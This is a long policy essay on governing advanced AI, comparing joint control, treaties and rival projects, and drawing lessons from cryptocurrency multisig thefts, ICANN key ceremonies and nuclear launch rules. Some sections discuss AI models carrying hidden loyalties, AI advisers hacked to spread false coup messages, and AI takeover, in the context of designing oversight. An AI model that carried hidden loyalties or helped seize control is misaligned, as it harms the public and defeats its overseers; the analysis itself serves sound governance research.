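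A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that the plan has detailed arrangements for destroying compute but almost none for settling disagreements before it comes to that. When the two countries clash over a research method in the scenario, their presidents bargain, threaten and shout until one gives way. One of the plan's authors replied that openness combined with mutual threats would still be better than the present situation, and invited better suggestions. That may be true, but a country is unlikely to let its rival hold a switch over its compute without knowing what would count as a reason to use it.

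### When cheating would not pay

Signing an agreement won't stop a member from breaking it if that member would rather race. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of two rivals that already have an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each rival. If one secretly breaks it, the other eventually finds out and races too.

Let W be the value of winning the race, p the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first state to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. The cheating state gets W only if the race avoids catastrophe and it then wins, so cheating is worth W × (1 − p) × q on average. Both states do better by keeping the agreement if

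W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for W and 10% for p. Since 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35, q has to be below 1/1.35, or about 74%. They round this to 75% in their main text, but at 75% cheating is worth 1.0125 and the agreement just fails. The rounding error matters less than the choice of W:

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | First cheat's chance of winning (q) must be below |
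|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last row, cheating is worthwhile even when being first brings no advantage and the odds of winning are equal. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise for W, the value of winning. A state that mostly wants to keep what it has would put W close to 1, while one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10. The relevant W may also be a leader's instead of a country's. A president who expected to rule the world after winning could have a much higher W than the citizens who would share the risk of catastrophe.

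If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as p > 1/W, but setting q to 1 in their own inequality leaves W × (1 − p) < 1, so p must be greater than 1 − 1/W. The two formulas agree only when W is 2. If W is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% instead of 67%, so the agreement holds at a lower risk than the printed formula implies. If W is 4, the correct threshold is 75% instead of 25%. Somebody using the printed formula would then consider the agreement safe at a 30% risk of catastrophe, although a state certain to win would get 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 by cheating, which is above the limit of 1.

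In the model, losing to a rival is also no better than catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit this is unrealistic, since most governments would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5, the 74% limit falls to 61%, because a failed gamble is less bad.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make a related correction in the opposite direction. In their model, an uncontrolled superintelligence can be much worse than defeat, and a moratorium can then serve each state's own interests. If a catastrophe counts as −1 in Aarne and Petrie's model, the limit rises from 74% to 81%. The two corrections nearly cancel at these values, giving a limit of 72%. Roussel and colleagues also find that racing is most tempting when the two states are almost level, which is discouraging for agreements between close rivals.

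### How AI research could raise the odds

A 74% limit looks safe if each state can detect the other's secret project within weeks, because the second state would then enter the race only slightly behind. The gap could be much larger if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a secret project uses AI systems to do research ten times faster than before. If it went unnoticed for three months, it would gain a lead worth 30 months of progress at the old pace, and its improved models would already be helping to build the next ones.

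Limits on the size of training runs wouldn't entirely prevent this. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state could obey such a limit and use its remaining chips to run AI systems that look for better algorithms. A limit on each side's total compute would slow that work too. Governments could verify compliance by tracking chips, without flexHEGs.

Another problem with long agreements is that chips keep accumulating. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that Plan A pauses progress in AI software from about 2030 but lets compute grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes AI-driven progress five times faster, a breakdown in 2033 would lead to a takeoff 25 times faster than it would be without the extra chips. A breakdown in 2040 would make it about 600 times faster, fitting a year of progress into less than a day. At that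 speed, whoever moved first would probably win before others could respond.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how growing compute could end an agreement. In Gan's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. After two years of growth in compute, it needs only 5.74 months. The leader then has less time to discover cheating and restart its own programme, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

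These dates come from assumed payoffs, so they cannot be used to predict how long a real pause would last. But they suggest that inspections good enough in the first year may not be good enough by the third.

A faster race might also be more dangerous, which would discourage cheating. If the chance of winning for the first side to cheat rose to 95%, with W still at 1.5, the agreement would survive only if the risk of catastrophe were at least about 30%. An agreement that is stable only because breaking it carries such a high risk of disaster offers little comfort. Both governments would also have to believe in the danger, and a leader who trusts their own engineers may not.

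*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends letting compute grow during an agreement, as long as the two sides arrange in advance to destroy that compute if the agreement collapses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recommends sharing the gains. Its model predicts that good verification will calm the early stages of a race, but that near the end it can lead a state that sees its rival about to succeed to rush out an unsafe system of its own. If both sides knew they would share the benefits, winning would be worth less compared with keeping the agreement. This would lower W, the number on which Aarne and Petrie's result depends most.

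### The draft superintelligence treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty with voting rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Human inspectors would do most of the checking at first, and tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would follow.

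An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It could adopt a new policy only if all its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would handle daily work such as tracking chips and proposing new limits, and each Council member could veto its decisions. Training runs between the two limits would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. A French laboratory training a medium-sized model would need both signatures, though France would have no vote.

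With two members, these are 2-of-2 rules. At the same 10% odds as in the earlier example of five key holders, the chance of capture is 1% and the chance of deadlock is 19%. This bias toward deadlock is sensible for a treaty meant to stop dangerous training, since the training doesn't happen if the members deadlock over permission.

It is less sensible when the limits need to become stricter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years while the Council disagreed, the ban would become much weaker, because a run just under the limit could produce what had once taken 27 times as much computation.

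The treaty addresses this in two ways. It would restrict research into better algorithms, which would also make it harder for a cheating state to pull ahead. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can also change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the change lapses unless the whole Council approves it. Aarne and Petrie's chips might lock when their approvers disagree, whereas under the treaty the old limits return. That removes the threat of a worldwide shutdown, but either country can undo an emergency restriction by withholding approval until the 30 days end.

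The Council also approves challenge inspections, which are visits to sites where a violation is suspected. If that decision requires consensus like the others, China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country run its own verification, including espionage and satellite surveillance.

A state that openly broke the treaty would face sanctions and, if those failed, whatever other means the members chose to disrupt its work. It would still have its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving chips in place gives less warning than destroying them would, since a country that had to rebuild its chip industry might need a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

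They also accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The comparison is fair as long as the ban holds, but the treaty lets the technical body make exceptions, even for training runs that the ban covers, if it considers the activity safe. The Council appoints the head of that body and can dismiss them. If the American and Chinese leaders both wanted exceptions for their own projects, no other country would have a vote to stop them.

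## The case for rival AI projects instead of a joint controller

A joint controller brings together model weights, chips and the legal authority to stop competitors. Good voting rules may make it hard to capture, but anyone who did capture it would face no other project of similar ability. Some writers therefore see the joint controller itself as the danger and prefer several separate projects that can watch one another and resist if somebody misuses one of them.

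Rival projects don need each other's approval before they act, as they would under a k-of-n rule. They check each other afterwards, and how well this works depends on what they can detect and what they can do about it.

### What a merger would remove

Forethought has published arguments on both sides. Before MacAskill proposed his joint project, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) judged merging all Western AGI development "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. The paper presents this judgement as tentative and argues more firmly that nobody should feel confident about centralising.

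Merging rival AI projects would remove the outsiders best able to spot wrongdoing. Forethought argues that if one project is years ahead, nobody else will know enough about how loyalties can be hidden in a model to look for them. If the project audited itself, the AI systems doing the audit might have the same hidden loyalty. Several projects of similar ability could audit one another, and a government could use one company's AI to monitor another company's AI in sensitive posts.

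A single project would probably also worsen everyone else's access to AI. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models soon and fairly cheaply, which keeps the rest of the world from falling too far behind. A single project could promise to do the same, but Forethought points out that this would be a policy choice, not something the project had to do to survive. The project would also be closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project much more closely than five.

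A central project might gain a monopoly without a law banning rivals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which suggests ways to make a single US government project safer, notes that such a project could take so much of the available compute that nobody else could train a frontier model.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that AI could help people build biological weapons, but calls the instinct to centralise access one of the least examined assumptions in the AI debate. Konwinski objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier, and wants a research commons with enough money to compete with them. This argument therefore also counts against the present arrangement, which has only a few rivals.

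Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management in the name of safety or security. This historical evidence is weaker because earlier technologies did not threaten to replace the soldiers and officials who can refuse an order.

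### Buying AI from several suppliers

Governments can support rivalry by buying from several AI projects. Suppose an army gets a third of its autonomous weapons from each of three projects, and each project independently has a 10% chance of having built a hidden loyalty into its systems. With a single supplier, there would be a 10% chance that the whole force was compromised. With three, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least a third of the force is compromised rises to about 27%.

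Whether this is a good trade depends on whether a third of the force could win. A third might win if everyone else stood aside, so the army would need to prepare the other two thirds to resist.

Three weapons manufacturers may also all depend on one AI project. Forethought warns that if one project is much better at military research, its systems may design most of the weapons, whoever builds them, and reuse the same flawed software. In another Forethought scenario, an army can choose from several AI advisers, but most officers use the best one. Plotters hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded.

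To prevent this, an army would have to reserve some of its work for the second- and third-best systems. That is hard to justify in wartime, when commanders care more about defeating a foreign enemy than about preserving competition among suppliers.

A second supplier also helps when the first one stops selling. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation stop model providers from picking the winners* describes how Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding product, from its Claude models in mid-2025 after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. A government already running a second system would cope better with such a cutoff than one that had to start looking for one.

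### States that build their own

For a state outside the United States and China, the cheapest way to get its own AI is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Switzerland has gone further and built a national model that no foreign company can withdraw. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a Swiss public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

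Matching the leaders takes far more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. MacAskill, in Forethought's proposal for a joint project, thinks other democracies might threaten to start a rival project, an "Airbus for AGI", and could actually build it if AGI takes long enough to arrive.

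Open weights also help criminals, who can download the same models as a small country's defence agency. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users.

### How close the rivals are

The leading AI companies have models of similar capability. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October 2026 at 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Mozilla equates eight points with about four months of progress, so Google was roughly six weeks behind. By 11 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record to 174, about two and a half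 months of progress on the same scale.

Open-weight models are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a proprietary model first reached the score of today's best open one. The other estimates come from Mozilla and from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Open-weight models compared | What the test measures | Lag behind proprietary models |
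|---|---|---|
| Best overall, Kimi K3.1 Pro (December) | General ability | 93 days |
| Best American, Amazon Ergo (December) | General ability | 177 days |
| Open models generally (September) | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| Best at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 (October) | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The longest lag is in cybersecurity, which is also one of the abilities most useful for a coup. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the leader's real advantage over the public could be larger.

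The trend is more encouraging for advocates of rival projects. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

But some of this catching up is copying, which becomes harder if the leader keeps its best model private. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, worries that so many open-weight models learn from Claude's outputs that they all write like Claude. In *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on a podcast discussion, 张 quotes him calling this a monoculture. Models that learned from the same source may also share its flaws, which would make them less useful for checking one another.

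There may also be fewer rivals in future. Forethought argues that rising costs needn't lead to a monopoly, because two projects can split the revenue and both make money if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. But Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals in a crash unless regulators act first.

### Racing, and answering to one government

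Supporters of joint control reply that rivals race and cut corners. Rival projects make it harder for one party to seize control, but any one of them can take a reckless step alone. If five projects each have an independent 10% chance of releasing something catastrophic, there is a 41% chance that at least one will, the same as under a 1-of-5 rule. *Could a company overpower nations* notes that keeping several companies at the same level would limit the leader's power but make it harder to prevent AI from taking over.

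Rivals also have less room to pause than MacAskill's joint project would. A company six weeks ahead of its nearest competitor can't pause for three months without losing its lead.

Forethought's earlier paper argues that competition also rewards some kinds of safety. Companies have reason to expose faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation could restrain the worst racing among Western companies. Merging their projects might also worsen the race with China, because China could merge its own projects in response, and it would be politically hard for a US project founded to beat China to slow down.

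This answer seems stronger for domestic racing than for the race with China, which would continue with or without a merger. It also depends on governments regulating several companies well, and a government that can do that could probably also run a decent single project.

Security is harder to judge. A single project would give thieves fewer targets, and the government would probably protect it better. But it would also hold more worth stealing, which would attract more serious attacks, and if it were big enough, it could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several small projects. Forethought expects centralising to keep model weights from terrorists more reliably than from China.

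Paul Christiano, speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a model halfway through a period of very fast progress, and the companies could then no longer slow down even if their own models were going wrong. He gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

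The other reply is that several companies in one country answer to the same government. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration plans to give more than two dozen AI firms national champion status to help them sell abroad. Firms that rely on this help may be less willing to resist the president who provides it.

Competition can make a company's refusal to help the government less effective. When Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on terms in 2026, other AI companies signed new deals. A president who wants help with something illegal needs only one capable supplier to agree, unless the others are prepared to stop it. Rival American projects are therefore a better check on the head of an AI company than on a president, and a check on the president probably has to include projects that the United States doesn't control.

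### Would a lead compound?

Much of the disagreement is about whether a lead in AI research would grow until nobody could restrain the leader. Better AI systems can do better AI research, even with the same chips, and so produce still better systems. A small lead could become overwhelming if this loop is strong, but if it soon stops, rivals will catch up as they do now.

Experts differ on how likely a strong loop is. In Patel's (2026) interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind describes it as something like ten years of progress in six months and gives it a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%.

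The progress Erdil describes is 20 times as fast as the old pace. Suppose a leader begins such a six-month burst with a three-month lead, and its rival begins an identical burst when it reaches the level where the leader's burst began. The table measures progress from that level, in the time it would have taken at the old pace.

| Months since the leader's burst began | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
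|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 months below zero | 3 months |
| 3 | 5 years | 0 | 5 years |
| 6 | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 9 | 10 years 3 months | 10 years | 3 months |

For three months the leader is five years ahead, which is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and December 2026. A rival six weeks behind would face a gap of two and a half years, and a rival six months behind would face the full ten years.

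Yet the lead never exceeds three months of calendar time, and the rival catches up if the leader doesn't interfere. So even with a very strong loop, the leader gains permanent control only if it can use those few months to stop others from catching up. Forethought lists several ways it might do that, including buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects.

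*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race has a single winner. It argues that even a developer who has aligned its AGI still faces other possible catastrophes, such as misuse or a gradual takeover by AI, so controlling AGI doesn't mean the developer can use it safely for any purpose. This is a good reason for a leader not to feel safe, but it is less reassuring for rivals, because a leader who can't use its own AI safely may still be able to disable its rivals' AI.

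Rivals also need to know that the leader is pulling away. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". If evaluators struggle to measure public models, competitors will have even more trouble judging a private one during the three months that matter.

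### Keeping the leader within reach

Forethought suggests ways to stop a lead from becoming decisive. Outsiders could oversee how the leading project trains and uses its AI. The leader could be required to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also be required to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

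Selling weights would limit the gap however fast the leader moved, but the models sold could be loyal to the leader. Rivals would need to inspect them with their own tools, which might not be good enough. The sales would also give thieves more places to steal powerful weights from. And somebody would have to enforce the rule against the most capable company in the world, which brings back the question of who controls the enforcer.

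Forethought also considers mixing the two approaches. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share its models with private companies that adapt and sell them. Or separate companies could keep developing AI but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. It thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

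Kokotajlo expects leads in AI to compound, but he still recommends having many rivals. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which he co-wrote, governments use the delay until 2040 to make all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The delay gives rivals years to close gaps that a burst of progress might otherwise make decisive. But the delay requires an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, so the balance among the companies depends on those governments continuing to cooperate.

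## Do separate key holders stay independent? Evidence from digital keys

Most proposals for shared control rely on several key holders deciding separately. Cryptocurrency companies have put this to the test. Many of them use k-of-n rules to protect customers' money, with billions of dollars at stake, and North Korean hackers keep trying to get past those rules. The thefts are unusually well documented because anyone can read the transactions on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that records who owns what. However, post-mortems cover only wallets that were robbed, so these cases can show how shared keys fail but not how often.

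### What secret sharing leaves open

Under Shamir's 2-of-3 scheme, one holder cannot work out the secret alone, even with unlimited computing power. The scheme can also protect against thefts at different times, if the holders replace their pieces. In the earlier example, the pieces 10, 13 and 16 came from a line that started at the secret, 7, and rose by 3 at each step. The holders can switch to another line that starts at 7 but rises by 5, which makes their new pieces 12, 17 and 22. A thief who copied the first holder's old 10 and later steals the second holder's new 17 will draw a line through the two and get 3 instead of 7. Shamir recommended changing the pieces frequently. The holders must also destroy their old pieces, because any two of those still give the secret.

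Shamir had in mind "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but his scheme requires only a certain number of pieces, so it works equally well if one person holds them all. It also can't ensure that the holders know what they are approving.

In most cryptocurrency wallets with several signers, each signer has their own complete key, and the software counts valid signatures instead of reassembling one secret. The wallet still depends on the signers being independent and well informed.

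### Ronin: five signatures from one break-in

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. In 2022, moving money from it to the larger Ethereum blockchain required signatures from five of nine computers called validators. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that the game's developer, Sky Mavis, chose five because some validators kept falling behind the rest.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, Sky Mavis asked for help with heavy traffic in November 2021 from the Axie DAO, a community organisation that ran another validator. The DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

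Hackers later tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and gained control of its four validators. They used the old permission to get the fifth signature. On 23 March 2022 they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million digital dollars, worth about $622 million according to Fortune (2022). Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, after a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

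Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each organisation involved. If nine separate organisations had run the validators, the attacker would have had about a 0.09% chance of obtaining five signatures. With Sky Mavis running four validators and separate organisations running the other five, the chance was about 4%, because the attacker had to break into only Sky Mavis and any one of the others. The forgotten permission raised the chance to 10%, the same as if Sky Mavis had guarded the money alone.

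The same calculation works for the earlier example of five keys, where each party has a 10% chance of being corrupted:

| Who holds the five keys | Chance of capture, 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate parties | 0.9% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| One party has two keys, three others have one each | 2.8% | 0.28% | 0.01% |
| One party has three keys, two others have one each | 10% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

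If one party holds three of the five keys, it can approve anything alone under a 3-of-5 rule. Requiring four approvals helps because the party then needs another key holder to agree, though it can still block anything by itself.

Sky Mavis raised Ronin's threshold from five validators to eight after the theft. This made the original reliability problem worse, because any two faulty validators could then stop withdrawals. Sky Mavis also blamed the theft on the small number of validators and set a long-term target of more than 100. Adding validators would help only if different organisations ran them, since a company running 60 of 100 could still approve a withdrawal alone under a majority rule.

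Even a large group can share a weakness. Chainflip, a service for swapping cryptocurrencies, has 150 validators, each of which is supposed to hold only a piece of a signing key. Signing takes 100 of them, and the key changes every three days. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes how a thief nevertheless took $12 million in a transaction signed with that key. Chainflip said it had found and fixed the cause but didn't publish its findings. A flaw in software that all the validators shared seems more likely than 100 separate break-ins.

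### Bybit: approving the wrong transaction

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The signers gave the hackers valid signatures, so the hackers didn't need to steal their keys.

The software company Curvegrid (2025) reports that Bybit's wallet required approval from three of six signers. The signers reviewed and approved transfers on a web page run by an outside company, Safe. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the hackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page's code, which kept working normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the code saved a copy of it and sent a different transaction to the signer's device to sign.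 It then restored the original details so that the next signer would also see a routine transfer.

The substituted transaction looked like a transfer of zero tokens, but it replaced the program that controlled Bybit's wallet with one written by the hackers. The old program had required three signatures for each transfer, and the new one let the hackers take everything. Bybit's signers thought they were approving a single action, but they were changing the wallet's rules, which required the same three signatures as a transfer.

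Requiring more signatures probably wouldn't have helped much. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes the signers as Bybit employees who relied on Safe's platform, so a fourth or fifth signer would have seen the same false page. A screen that all the approvers trust is a shared weakness, like a flaw common to several AI reviewers.

The signers' own devices may have shown them the real transaction, but in a form that was very hard to read. The clearest warning was a code of 1 where an ordinary transfer has 0, and Bybit had previously approved a legitimate transaction with that code. Rivas and colleagues think devices that display more readable details would help. They also suggest a service that checks each transaction against preset policies, and a simpler wallet that can only make ordinary transfers. The simpler wallet looks like the best protection because it works even when every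 signer is careless.

### Two thefts in 2026

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. A five-member Security Council had administrative control over the exchange, and two signatures were enough to approve a transaction. BlockSec (2026) found that the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign harmful transactions in advance. Solana approvals normally expire quickly if unused, but the attacker used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely, and so could collect the signatures first and choose when to use them.

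Drift had also just changed the council's arrangements so that decisions took effect immediately, according to a TRM Labs analysis quoted by The Hacker News (2026). Nobody had time to notice the takeover and object. Drift said in a statement on X that the attack had exploited no flaw in its programs and that it had no evidence of stolen recovery phrases, the words that can recreate a private key (The Hacker News, 2026).

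The 2-of-5 threshold was also a mistake, since capture was about nine times as likely under 2-of-5 as under 3-of-5 in the earlier example. But an expiry date on the signatures or a day's delay might have stopped this theft even with that threshold.

The Binance theft in October was far larger. According to Greig (2026), *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, hackers offered a software engineer a fake job and, at the second interview, had the engineer download an assignment containing malicious code. From the engineer's computer they reached two others and then the company's internal service for signing transactions. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published soon after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. The hackers apparently didn't need one, because they could submit withdrawals to a service that would sign them. The FBI blamed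 North Korea, which denied responsibility.

This case tests a k-of-n rule less directly, because neither account gives the number of people who had to approve a withdrawal, but it is more useful as a test of emergency response. Binance noticed the first transfers, worth almost $400 million, and began investigating, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin then left, and the total reached $6.34 billion. The company admitted that it lost valuable time because it had to work out how to revoke access during the attack. An AI project that relied on a kill switch would need to practise using it beforehand.

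### The internet's root key

The best-known successful example of shared keys protects the internet's address system. The system's top-level directory, called the root zone, tells computers where to find the records for endings such as .com or .uk. Computers check that the directory is genuine using digital signatures, which ultimately depend on one master key that the non-profit ICANN keeps.

About every three months, ICANN uses the master key in a ceremony at one of two secure sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers from different countries, and at least three must take part. Their physical keys open boxes holding smartcards, and three of those cards activate the device that contains the master key. ICANN employees control the safes, so neither group can act alone. Everyone follows a published script, auditors attend, and ICANN streams the event live.

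The procedure includes a check that Bybit lacked. Verisign prepares the batch of shorter-lived keys that the master key will sign. Before the device signs them, a Verisign representative reads out a fingerprint of the batch, and the people in the room compare it with the one on their screen. An attacker would have to tamper with both copies to deceive them. The signing equipment also has no network connection, so hackers can't reach it the way they did at Ronin and Binance.

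This sturdiness slows the process, but ICANN can usually accept delays because it signs months ahead. In February 2020, a faulty safe lock delayed a ceremony by several days without disrupting the internet. Two months later, the pandemic prevented the volunteers from travelling. Some sent ICANN's staff the keys to their boxes and watched remotely, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three. ICANN streamed this ceremony too, but that day its employees held keys that the volunteers normally keep from them. Ronin's forgotten permission also began as a sensible response to unusual circumstances.

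The volunteers have very little discretion, so the ceremonies are weak evidence that outsiders could use a veto under pressure. The volunteers don't decide what goes into the root zone, and couldn't remove a country's domain or stop Verisign from publishing an ordinary change. They could refuse to attend, but five of a site's seven volunteers would have to do so to block a ceremony there, and ICANN could use the other site or appoint new volunteers. Their main job is to make sure that nobody uses the key in secret. That is valuable, and the ceremonies are good evidence that outsiders can guard a key in this way. But it is much easier than deciding whether an AI model is safe to release, a decision that powerful people might have strong reasons to dispute.

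### Votes that people can buy

Blockchain organisations such as the Axie DAO often let members vote in proportion to the tokens they own. In principle thousands of people share control, but when the analysis company Chainalysis examined ten major organisations in 2022, it found that less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. In an organisation with 10,000 holders, fewer than 100 people could then decide every vote if they agreed.

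These counts are approximate, since one person can own several accounts and an exchange can keep many customers' tokens in one. Concentration also doesn't prove abuse. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) studied Compound, Uniswap and ENS, three prominent organisations with token voting, and also found that a few accounts held most of the votes. However, those accounts rarely overturned what the other voters wanted. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary decisions, but less so about a rare decision worth a great deal to one large holder.

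An attacker can even borrow the votes. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for the length of a single transaction, used it to get more than two thirds of the votes in a project called Beanstalk, and approved a proposal that sent the project's reserves to the attacker. Beanstalk lost around $180 million. It could have prevented this by counting only votes from people who had held their tokens for some time before the proposal.

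Any AI arrangement that sells votes along with shares has a milder version of the problem. MacAskill's joint project would sell voting shares to states, but it could refuse a buyer. Bostrom's open global investment would let anyone buy shares, so if those shares carried votes, its rules would need to limit how many votes one buyer could collect, directly or through other people.

### Split weights and signed chip rules

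Ronin is the most relevant warning for split model weights. MacAskill's proposal gives each of nine founding states a piece, and decryption takes six. Suppose a cyberattack leads the four other Five Eyes countries to store their pieces temporarily on American government servers. The United States would then hold five pieces and need only one more to decrypt the weights. The treaty could forbid any founder from storing or using another's piece, and require new pieces after any emergency exception. Inspectors would also have to check who ran the machines, because a list of nine countries wouldn't show whether several of them used the same contractor.

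Signed chip rules are more exposed to what happened at Bybit. A ruleset is software, and an official who approves it on a screen has to trust that the screen shows the right file. Each approver could build the ruleset from the source code with its own tools, then compare fingerprints with the others before signing. This would catch a substituted file, though not a flaw in source code that all the approvers had misunderstood. A signature should also apply to one exact version and expire within days if the others don't sign. Otherwise someone could collect approvals from different governments over several years and use them together, much as Drift's attacker did over a few weeks.

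The root zone's ceremonies would suit chip rules fairly well, because Aarne and Petrie suggest updates that last about three months. Engineers from each approver could meet, compare fingerprints and sign in front of observers. But their governments would have to negotiate the ruleset first, and a ceremony wouldn't resolve their disagreements. Ceremonies would suit model weights less well. Founders could hold one each time they decrypted a model, but they couldn't gather for every use of a model that runs all day.

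Stolen weights would also be harder to recover than stolen money. Binance's partners froze about $2.85 billion, nearly half of what the hackers took, and Sky Mavis promised to repay its users. Nobody can freeze a copied model, and the thief could make more copies within hours, so discovering the theft six days later would help little. The founders should limit how fast data can physically leave the building, which would slow a thief who had already deceived every key holder.

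## Do shared-command rules bind the person at the top? Evidence from armed forces

Cryptocurrency firms use shared keys mainly to keep thieves out. Armed forces have a harder problem, because the person most able to misuse a weapon may also be entitled to give orders about it. Their rules for sharing control of nuclear weapons are strict, but most constrain the people who carry out a launch order, not the person who gives it. The clearest exception is a missile that needed keys from two governments.

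### Two people and a coded lock

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. The rule protects against a single insider who has taken a bribe, lost their mind or misread an instruction. The American Titan II missile, for example, would launch only if two people turned keys at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein 2018, *Two-man rule*).

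Today's Minuteman III missile needs "launch votes" from two separate crews, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article from a US Air Force public affairs office. To cast one vote, the two officers in an underground launch centre must turn a key and three switches simultaneously.

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a warhead from arming until somebody enters the right code. It protects even against people who act together, because a thief, a rogue crew or an ally with the weapon on its territory can't use it just by having it. Such locks delay unauthorised use but can't rule it out, since experts with enough time might get round them. They also don't stop anyone who knows the code.

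### The disputed code of eight zeros

Minuteman missiles had a similar lock, which crews operated from a panel in the launch centre. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who later founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, said that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and every crew knew it.

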